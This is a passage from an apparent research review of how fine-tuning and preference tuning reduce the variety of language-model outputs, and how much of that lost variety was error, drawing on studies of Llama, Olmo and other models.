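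Xiao and colleagues also looked for the problem in Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. For each prompt they drew two answers and compared their probabilities under the reference model. In most pairs one answer was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because a longer answer is nearly always far less probable than a shorter one, as they note. A model can also recommend tea in thousands of differently worded sentences, so we can't tell how often it does so from the probabilities of two particular texts.

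Preference matching, the proposed remedy, drops the reference model from the penalty and rewards the trained model for spreading its probability across answers. At the optimum, the trained model gives each answer the probability that the reward model implies. The pure form produced meaningless text, so the researchers limited the method to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model. On Llama 2 7B, a measure of the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57.

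Matching the split in raters' preferences is a sensible goal for drinks, opinions and poems, but a poor one for facts. If 60% of raters pick the correct date of a battle, a model that matches them gives the wrong date 40% of the time. Preference collapse is a Goodhart failure only where the minority's answer is also good.

Preference collapse is possible because raters disagree, but Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. Their argument holds even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so collecting better ratings would not help. Better ratings would help with typicality bias, because that bias is already present in the ratings.

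### Elias in the lighthouse

In supervised fine-tuning, the range of the example answers should matter a great deal. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares Llama models fine-tuned on text from one other model with the same models fine-tuned on text from several. The single-source models were worse at predicting a test set of human writing. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that the same training method produced different amounts of variety depending on the example data. Fine-tuning therefore need not narrow a model, and according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it can correct both too little and too much variety.

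*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace one repetitive habit, writing about lighthouses, back to its data. Hamilton and Mimno gave each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five plain requests such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including Elara, Mara, keeper and clockmaker.

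Only the Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched the data of Olmo 3. They used a classifier to find fiction and counted 78,958 stories in the post-training data, of which 3,053, or 3.8%, contained one of the 11 words. They argue that the words' frequency in this data cannot explain how often models use them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, nonetheless describe the search as an "end-to-end attribution" that traced the pattern to its source documents.

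The table compares the Olmo model's own stories with its post-training stories and with 2,700 contemporary English novels, in uses per million words.

| Word | Stories the model writes | Stories in its post-training data | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 108 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 893 | 53 | 2.7 |

The model uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as its post-training stories do, and "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often. If anything, the count of 3,053 overstates the lighthouse pattern, because it includes any story with a mayor or a baker.

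Typicality bias does not easily explain these figures. "Elara" is almost absent from novels and from the web text that base models learn from, so a preference for text that a base model finds probable would hardly favour it. Something in post-training must have made it more common. The share of stories with one of the words was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, so the later stages are a plausible source of the increase. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so their figures do not show whether the judgements favoured lighthouses or whether both answers had them.

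Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety is the reason, though they did not test this. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult material. If training teaches a model to avoid both, a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper may be among the few patterns left. There may also be a simpler explanation. Most requests in the post-training data are probably more specific than "Write a story", and the lighthouse stories are concentrated in the groups of generic fiction. The comparison should use the share of lighthouse stories among answers to very open requests, which could be well above 3.8%.

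Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found repeated names in a study of 20 models writing in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if each model drew from 14 equally common names. When the researchers banned the usual names, the models began overusing others. A few overused names in the example data would not produce that result, which suggests a more general tendency to concentrate on some answer, whatever the data contain.

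### The chat template

Developers also wrap nearly all post-training examples in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared each tuned model's responses to the same requests with and without the template. They tested five models on nine tasks, including story completion, explanations and travel recommendations, and measured variety with embeddings or the entropy of the topics.

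Answers were less varied with the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, the average distance between answers from Llama 3 8B was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the lost variety. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar result for metaphors about time. Without templates, 14 models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

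This is probably because the markers match those in the conversations the model saw in post-training, and so bring out the behaviour it learned there. Leaving them out moves the model some way back towards predicting ordinary text. On this account, the template triggers the loss but is only part of its cause. *Mind the Gap* (2025) supports this with stories that continue a short human-written opening. The tuned models' stories were less varied than those of their base models even without the template, and adding it usually reduced variety further.

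Dropping the template lowers performance. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a public set of examples in the usual format. The model solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24% without it, compared with 26% for the base model. Without the template, it also followed precise instructions about half as often. Some of the extra variety therefore comes from the model no longer doing quite what the user asked.

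They then trained another copy on the same examples without a template. This copy solved 44% of the mathematics problems and followed instructions as well as the first. Its answers were more varied than those of the model with the template on eight of the nine tasks, but it did worse at writing code, 13% against 16%. Although the experiment covers only one small model, the greater variety with equal or better results on most tests suggests that the usual format leaves a model below the frontier, and that some of the apparent trade-off comes from a convention that developers could change.

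## The view that most of the lost variety was error

A base model, like a tuned model without its chat template, often strays from the request, and a measure of variety counts each stray reply as a new answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on open-ended requests from real chatbot users. The base model gave 3.15 times as many distinct answers, but the tuned model's answers had an average quality score 5.95 times as high.

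Some researchers conclude that tuning mainly removes answers nobody wanted. If they are right, the measured fall in variety overstates the loss of useful variety, and a measure that excluded bad answers would show little or no loss.

### Several answers in one reply

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this on questions with more than one defensible answer. They used 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open requests for information or advice. They drew five answers to each from the base version of Llama 2 7B and five from its chat version.

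On the disputed questions, GPT-4 rated the chat model's answers 4.78 out of 5 for helpfulness and the base model's 2.21. The chat answers were also more alike, with an average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model. But the chat answers were about 11 times as long, and Lake and colleagues suspected that each one combined the content of several base answers.

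*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers, over many draws, match the spread of answers in a target population. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in a single reply. Suppose informed people split evenly on a question. A model with distributional pluralism would answer yes in half its replies and no in the other half, while a model with Overton pluralism would explain both positions every time. The second model's replies would be nearly identical, but each reader would learn about more views.

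Lake and colleagues found such a shift. GPT-4 sorted each reply to the disputed questions into yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the chat model far more often presented both and was more consistent across its five replies.

They also used the open requests to check whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated how helpful each of five base answers was and how fully a chat answer covered its information. The chat answer usually covered the helpful base answers, and the base answers with information missing from it were mostly unhelpful.

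However, five samples will miss most rare ideas. If a base model gives a particular useful answer 1% of the time, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including it. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare answers even rarer. They acknowledge that their comparison cannot detect the loss of a view that is missing from the base model's answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's answers with views that people hold, including uncommon ones, and checking automated judges against human assessments.

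The argument also suits some tasks better than others. One reply can set out both sides of a dispute or list ten plots, but a story has to follow one plot. If a model writes the same story for everyone, nothing else in the reply makes up for the other stories the model could have written.

### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which works for both stories and programs. In its simplest form, it is the number of different good answers divided by the number of answers drawn. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers, three of them good, for a score of 0.3. A tuned model gives ten good answers, but only four are different, so its score is 0.4. An ordinary diversity measure would rank the base model far ahead, with ten different answers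 to four, but a user gets more from the tuned one.

Shypula and colleagues first tested models on writing computer programs, to avoid relying on a judge. They wrote 108 tasks that specify only the input, for example a list of rows with four numbers each, and let the model choose what the program does. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The researchers counted a program as good if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two programs as the same if their outputs matched on every test. For fiction, they used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini score quality and similarity. The models were base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

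The table shows how preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) differed from the others. The numbers are effect sizes, or differences in standard deviations. Values above about 0.8 are usually called large.

| Comparison | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variety, against base models | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Effective variety, against base models | +1.29 | +1.53 |
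| Effective variety, against SFT models | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference tuning sharply reduced ordinary variety, measured by embedding distance for programs and by the judge's similarity scores for stories, but increased effective variety in both tasks. The one weak result was DPO's gain over SFT on programs, which was not statistically significant. Larger models had more effective variety than smaller ones in the same family, whereas the smallest models in *NoveltyBench* gave the most distinct answers.

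The results for programs need some caution. The standard for a good program is low, since one that returns its input unchanged would pass. The score in the table is also the share of pairs of programs that differ, not the simple fraction above, and the published formula counts a working program and a broken one as different. Five identical working programs and five broken ones would therefore score 0.56 (25 of 45 pairs), although they give a user only one distinct working program. The formula for stories does not have this flaw, because it multiplies the two stories' quality scores.

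When Shypula and colleagues compared only the programs that worked, the preference-tuned models' programs were less varied than the SFT models', so not all of the lost variety was error. Tuning had removed many failures but had also narrowed the range of working programs. Effective variety still rose because the first effect was larger. Karouzos and colleagues later measured the two effects separately for Olmo 3.

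Whether the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety can depend on how many answers a user draws. Suppose model A gives a good answer 30% of the time, spread evenly over 20 possibilities, while model B always gives a good answer but has only four. A user who draws one answer is better off with B, but a user who draws many will find more distinct good answers with A.

| Answers drawn | Different good answers from A | Different good answers from B |
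|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 4.0 |

B is better for someone who reads ten answers, but A is much better for someone who can draw a hundred and easily discard the bad ones, perhaps with a program that checks them. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per task and say that further work should test whether some kinds of model stop producing new programs sooner than others.

### Models that vary more than people do

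In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han report that some models are more varied than the people they imitate, as we would expect if much of a model's variety is error.

They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the four jokes with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should resemble. If people told the four jokes equally often, their collision probability would be 0.25 and the ratio would be 1.2. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

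The researchers tested four small chat models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. Three models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth started close to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real respondents' answers, and after about 3,000 examples all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller amounts of data could make a model worse. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

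On programming problems, the researchers compared the structural variety of the models' programs with that of correct solutions written by people. Before fine-tuning, the median ratio of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models more varied than the human solutions and both Gemma models less varied. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. The comparison included every model program that Python could parse, correct or not, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been error.

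Their theory explains why error can make a model either narrower or broader than people. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that two people agree half the time. A model fitted to a small sample might split 60 to 40, and another 40 to 60. Both have a collision probability of 0.52, compared with 0.5 for people, so chance errors in either direction make a model narrower. Putting probability on answers that people hardly ever give makes a model broader.

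They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. With a divergence of 0.01, the gap can be at most 0.1, so a model that fits people's answers closely must also have about the right variety. This bound is useful for survey answers but probably uninformative for whole stories, because the divergence can easily exceed 1 over hundreds of words and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

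This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's outputs. It is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because the example answers used to train them do not come from a representative sample of their users. The experiments did not include preference tuning, so they provide no evidence about its effects.

### When the repeated answer is wrong

If tuning removed mostly errors, the answer that remains should usually be right. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that tuned models often repeat one answer whether it is right or wrong. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions and grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

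Losing variety removes a useful warning sign. A common way to detect a model's mistakes is to ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. When all the replies agree, this method treats right and wrong answers alike. Wrong answers can therefore be useful if they show that the model is unsure.

In a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers to a question fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one. Part of that gap may come from rambling base-model answers that share few words, and losing those would do no harm. The figure also varied widely between tuned models, from 5.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.5% for one made with the Tülu 3 recipe, so developers may be able to avoid most of this loss of variety.

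### Better stories that are more alike

A more serious objection is that each answer can improve while the set as a whole becomes less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

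The raters gave higher scores to stories from both groups with access to AI than to stories written without it. When writers could get up to five AI ideas, novelty was 8.1% higher and usefulness, which covered suitability for the audience and prospects of publication, was 9.0% higher. But the stories within each of these groups were also more similar. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the stories written without AI.

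Each rater read only six stories, probably too few to notice this. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma in which each writer gains from using AI, but readers get a narrower range of stories if all writers use it.

Defenders of the error view can point out that the gains went to writers who had scored lower on an earlier word test of creativity, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. If the weak stories were also the odd ones, improving them would make the stories more alike without losing anything good. Comparing variety among equally rated stories would help settle this.

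AI help can also reduce variety in style without changing the content. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers over 880,000 texts. It reports that differences in writing complexity shrank in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This part of the evidence is correlational, and the abstracts had already been growing more alike.

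The experiment by Sourati and colleagues is more convincing. They had three models rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance of complexity fell by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source in their main results. They reported falls of 21 to 50%, although one of the ten is nearer 18%. The variance rose in one combination, but not significantly. The meaning barely changed, and 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95.

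Some of the lost variance was presumably bad grammar. But the original texts also carried information about their authors. In a further test, programs that predict traits such as age, politics and personality from writing did worse on the rewritten versions. For age, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, where random guessing scores 0.244. Sourati and colleagues note that this makes both research and surveillance harder, so not everyone would count it as a loss. The three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, are now several generations old.

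*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. The combined results showed a small but statistically significant tendency for people's work to be more alike when they used AI, which publication bias did not explain. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a piece made with AI would be more similar to the others than one made without it about 59% of the time. The effect was stronger when the task restricted the ideas people could propose, and De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest that it may persist after people stop using AI. They interpret it as creative variety being reorganised rather than creativity being lost, with small effects that add up when many people use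 similar systems.

### Whether the narrowing comes from the prompts

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, reply that the writers' stories converged because the AI's ideas were so alike. Doshi and Hauser had sent GPT-4 the same short request for every writer with the same topic. When Wan and Kalman repeated that request 30 times for one topic, the plots had an average similarity of 91.0 out of 100. They then had a model write 300 plots as ten invented characters with different backgrounds and tastes, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9.

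When they gave writers random plots from this collection, the stories were no more alike than those written without AI. The similarity score was 0.49 points lower with one plot and 0.36 lower with up to five, and neither difference was statistically significant. The study included only 97 stories, but the confidence interval for one plot, about −1.5 to +0.5, excludes the rise of 0.87 that Doshi and Hauser found. In another of their analyses, stories based on one plot appeared more varied than stories written without AI, but the difference was not significant under a more cautious test.

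The experiment tested only variety, so it does not show whether the stories would have earned the higher ratings. But it weakens the claim that AI help must make people's work more alike. The loss of variety in Doshi and Hauser's experiment depended on many people receiving answers to the same plain request, which will remain common as long as most users type a short question and accept the first reply.

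## Where in training variety is lost, and how much of the loss is removed error

The four explanations lead to different predictions about the loss of variety. If narrow example data causes the loss, variety should fall during supervised fine-tuning. If the penalised objective or raters' taste for the familiar causes it, most of the loss should come later, in preference tuning. If the lost variety was mostly error, the loss should shrink when researchers count only correct answers. If the trade-off is unavoidable, variety should fall wherever reliability rises.

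### An early dispute

The 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation, settled on 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The post's pseudonymous author, janus, linked this to RLHF. OpenAI had said little about how it trained the model, and later it emerged that the company had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples without RLHF.

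*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared that model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not settle on 97. Over four prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. The researchers argued that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its base model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They also noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the post, showed RLHF making a model less well calibrated.

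A commenter replied that text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card verse, whereas text-davinci-002 could easily switch topics and forms, and that next-token entropy might not capture this difference. For example, if a model ends every story with a wedding party but has many ways to word each sentence, its token probabilities may look normal even though its stories are all alike.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of whole outputs. They found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. They mainly used smaller models from one family, Pythia.

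Later studies traced the loss of variety to different stages of training. *Mind the Gap* collected 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts from two older Olmo families, and found that DPO reduced variety most, SFT less and RLVR hardly at all. On reasoning tasks, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, traced the loss to SFT. During SFT, the share of problems their models solved on the first attempt rose, but the share they solved at least once in several attempts fell. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this decline. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent decline of this kind in models trained with reinforcement learning. Models that solved more problems in one attempt generally also solved more when given five or ten.

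Success over several attempts is a poor measure of variety, however. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that if a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that can produce only one correct solution gets the same score as one that can produce fifty, if they succeed equally often. The conflicting results on reasoning therefore don't show what happened to variety.

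### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues designed their study to separate the effects of the training method from those of the training data. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, that descend from the same base model along three lines.

The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through DPO on about 200,000 pairs and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct line answers directly and goes through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples come from several sources, including three OpenAI models. Its SFT stage starts from the weights of the Think line after SFT, not from the base model. The third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model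 in six variants, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general mix. None of the three lines uses a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested every version on 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics, general instructions, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning to compare only final answers. They measured variety using distinct word sequences, average embedding distance, a contradiction classifier and the Vendi score. The percentages below use embedding distance.

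### Where each line lost its variety

| Line | Variety left after SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no SFT) | (no DPO) | 93% |

Averaged over the 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT, and its variety hardly changed after that. Instruct lost 38% by the end of SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO. By the Vendi score, the 16 answers to a prompt amounted to about 1.8 different ones in both finished models, compared with 3.4 for the base model.

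The Instruct line began from the Think weights, so its variety first fell to 38% of the base level and then rose to 62% during a second round of SFT. Supervised fine-tuning therefore both reduced variety and restored some of it in the same family of models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to broader data. That is plausible, but the second dataset also dropped the written reasoning and added examples of calling software tools, so it differed in more than the number of sources.

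The averages hide large differences between tasks. At SFT, Think lost 80% of its variety on one-sentence news summaries and 45% on a test of following precise instructions. DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 63 points on a test of predicting a program's output, but by only 2 points on difficult requests from real users. On school mathematics, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37 points.

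Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's variety and slightly reduced Instruct's, although both used the same method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's variety was already at its lowest level and could only increase, while Instruct's could still fall.

RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety but gained little accuracy. Its variants solved 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In comparisons of stories, a language-model judge chose RL-Zero's and the base model's about equally often. Most variants apparently stayed close to the base model, but after longer training on code, one raised its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from about 2% to 67%.

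### Answering without written reasoning

Think's outputs might be narrow because it reasons before it answers, which could lead every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the Think models had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on school mathematics and by 32 points on both HumanEval and geometry.

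On 12 of the 15 tasks, embedding distance changed by less than 0.06, while the average gap between the base model and Think was 0.20, so the narrowing on these tasks comes from the model's weights, not the format of the reply. Karouzos and colleagues say that removing the reasoning restored variety "in no case", but their scores for summaries contradict this.

| Summaries of | Think's variety with reasoning | Without reasoning | Base model's variety |
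|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| News articles, in a few sentences | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| News articles, in one sentence | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The summaries also got worse without reasoning. For Reddit posts, the judge preferred Think's summary to the reference summary 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. For the longer news summaries, the figure fell from 98% to 50%. At least part of the recovered variety was therefore probably error. Think had also never learned to answer without reasoning, so the test may partly measure how it performs in an unfamiliar situation.

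### Removed error and real narrowing

Six of the 15 tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues calculated variety both over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones. If tuning removes only errors, variety among the correct answers should stay the same, so any drop there is a loss of variety beyond the removal of errors.

On MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, variety across all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the finished Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.196 to 0.064. These are drops of 0.202 and 0.132, so about 65% of the loss was a narrowing of correct answers rather than the removal of wrong ones.

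The paper's text gives a share of only 38% for MBPP. The same calculation on the finished models gives higher shares than the text for MBPP and most of the other tasks.

| Task | Real narrowing according to the text | Calculated from the finished Think and Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Python exercises (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
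| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct only) |

The order of the tasks is the same in both columns. For MBPP, though, most of the loss was error by one column but not the other, so neither figure is strong evidence alone.

How much of the lost variety is removed error depends on whether the base model's variety came mainly from wrong answers. On the instruction test, the base model's correct answers were nearly as varied as all its answers (0.333 against 0.349), so removing the wrong ones could not explain much of the loss. On HumanEval, its variety was 0.411 over all answers but 0.123 over correct ones, so most of the variety came from programs that failed.

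The measurements at both ends of the scale have weaknesses. The instruction test's checker looks only at an answer's form, such as its length or layout, so a badly written answer can pass. Some of the "real" narrowing there may therefore be the removal of poor writing. On HumanEval, the base model solved very few problems. Karouzos and colleagues give its accuracy as 18% in one table and 1.6% in another. The variety of its correct answers was therefore measured only on the few problems it solved more than once, which were probably the easiest and may have had the fewest possible solutions. If so, the study understates the real narrowing.

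A second measure, which compares the structure of programs instead of their embeddings, gave similar results. Among correct programs, the average difference in structure fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think on MBPP, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

Stories have no correct answer, so this method doesn't work on them. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 different ones, and each finished model's to 2.6. By embedding distance, variety fell by about 63%. When GPT-4.1 mini compared stories two at a time, it preferred the finished models' to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The base model plainly wrote many bad stories, but these comparisons can't show whether the lost stories included good ones.

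### Sixteen versions of one answer

Variety is useful for majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. On school mathematics, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. RL-Zero gained 22 to 26 points, but Think gained only 0.4 because its 16 answers were nearly identical and so contained little more information than one.

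But Think was already right 93% of the time, so it could have gained at most 7 points. Karouzos and colleagues make a fairer comparison on algebra, between two models that were each right about 49% of the time. Voting added 7 points for Think with its reasoning suppressed and 15 points for the mathematics variant of RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

How much voting helps probably depends on whether a model's mistakes are consistent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that it depends on the variety of correct answers, but all correct answers to an algebra problem end in the same number, so they count as votes for the same answer however the model reached them. Suppose two models are each right half the time. One always solves the same 50 problems out of 100 and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, so voting leaves it at 50%. The other has an even chance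 on every problem, and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers, so the correct number nearly always gets the most votes and accuracy approaches 100%.

The algebra results fit this account. RL-Zero found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 79% of the problems, while Think without reasoning did so on 68%. Think's errors were more often repeats of the same mistake, much as Liu found for factual questions. Varied correct answers and scattered mistakes may still have a common cause, which would explain why they occurred together in this study.

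Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, the majority answer from every model, including the base model, was right less often than a single answer. Voting selects the misconception if it is the most common answer.

On code, a narrower model can fall behind when the user can test many attempts. Think, the narrower model, solved 88% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and Instruct solved 81%. With 16 attempts, Instruct was slightly ahead, solving 98% to Think's 96%.

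### How far one family of models can be trusted

All these results come from one family of models at one size, which is small by current standards. The three lines also differ from each other in more than one way. The Instruct line inherits the Think weights, so the similar variety of the two finished models (38% and 34%) is weaker evidence of a common floor than if the lines had developed independently.

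The temperature of 0.6 is lower than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. The lower setting reduced the base model's variety by 11% on average, far less than the 62% that Think lost at SFT. But Karouzos and colleagues checked only the base model, so it is unclear how much variety a higher temperature would restore in the tuned models. Some test material also appears in the post-training data, with an overlap of 7 to 30% for HumanEval, the instruction test, two of the mathematics tests and two others. A model that has seen a solution may repeat it, although the researchers found the same patterns on the tasks with little overlap.

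The training stage that removes the most variety differs even within the Olmo family. *Mind the Gap* used the same story prompts as Karouzos and colleagues and found the sharpest drop at DPO in the older models. In Olmo 3, SFT removed 49 to 56% of the variety on these prompts and DPO only 6 to 9%. DPO alone therefore cannot explain the loss, and a finding about one release may not hold for the next.

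Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) provide better evidence that SFT can narrow a model by itself. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on a public set of instructions and example answers. On short stories, the overlap in wording between a model's answers roughly doubled or more in five of the six, while a language-model judge gave their stories higher quality scores. For OLMo 2 13B, overlap rose from 12.3 to 24.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and quality rose from 3.7 to 4.8 out of 5. The exception was Qwen3 8B, which had already had other post-training and kept trying to reason before it wrote. The overlap scores measure wording, the one respect in which Olmo 3's tuned stories looked more varied than the base model's. Variety fell in both studies, but their results differ on whether wording became less varied.

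### What the four explanations gain and lose

In the Think line, the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, improved both reliability and variety on several tasks. Between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning, the judge's preference for the model's longer news summaries over the reference summaries rose from 92 to 98%, and the variety of those summaries rose from 0.059 to 0.091. On the instruction test, accuracy rose from 75 to 79% and variety from 0.165 to 0.196. Since the model could still gain in both respects after DPO, it was below the frontier, and at least part of the earlier loss of variety was avoidable. RL-Zero gives some support to the view that the trade-off is unavoidable, because most of its variants kept their variety and stayed unreliable.

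The view that the training objective causes the loss of variety does not explain the largest single loss, which happened in SFT. SFT uses no reward and no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum of penalised training does not apply to it. The view better explains DPO, which narrowed Instruct by 23 points. DPO narrowed Think by only 4 points, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to small updates. Once a model's answers are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected answers are too, so training has little to push apart. The researchers also suggest that dropping the KL penalty may be necessary to keep more variety, but their study can't show this because it has no reinforcement learning stage with a penalty for comparison. Instruct also narrowed further during reinforcement learning without the penalty.

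The effect of reinforcement learning on variety seems to depend on the starting model. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one kind of answer and suppressed the others. But Rath and colleagues cite a study in which GRPO increased token entropy in two models that had learned to reason from other models' examples. Think, which had learned in the same way, also became slightly more varied.

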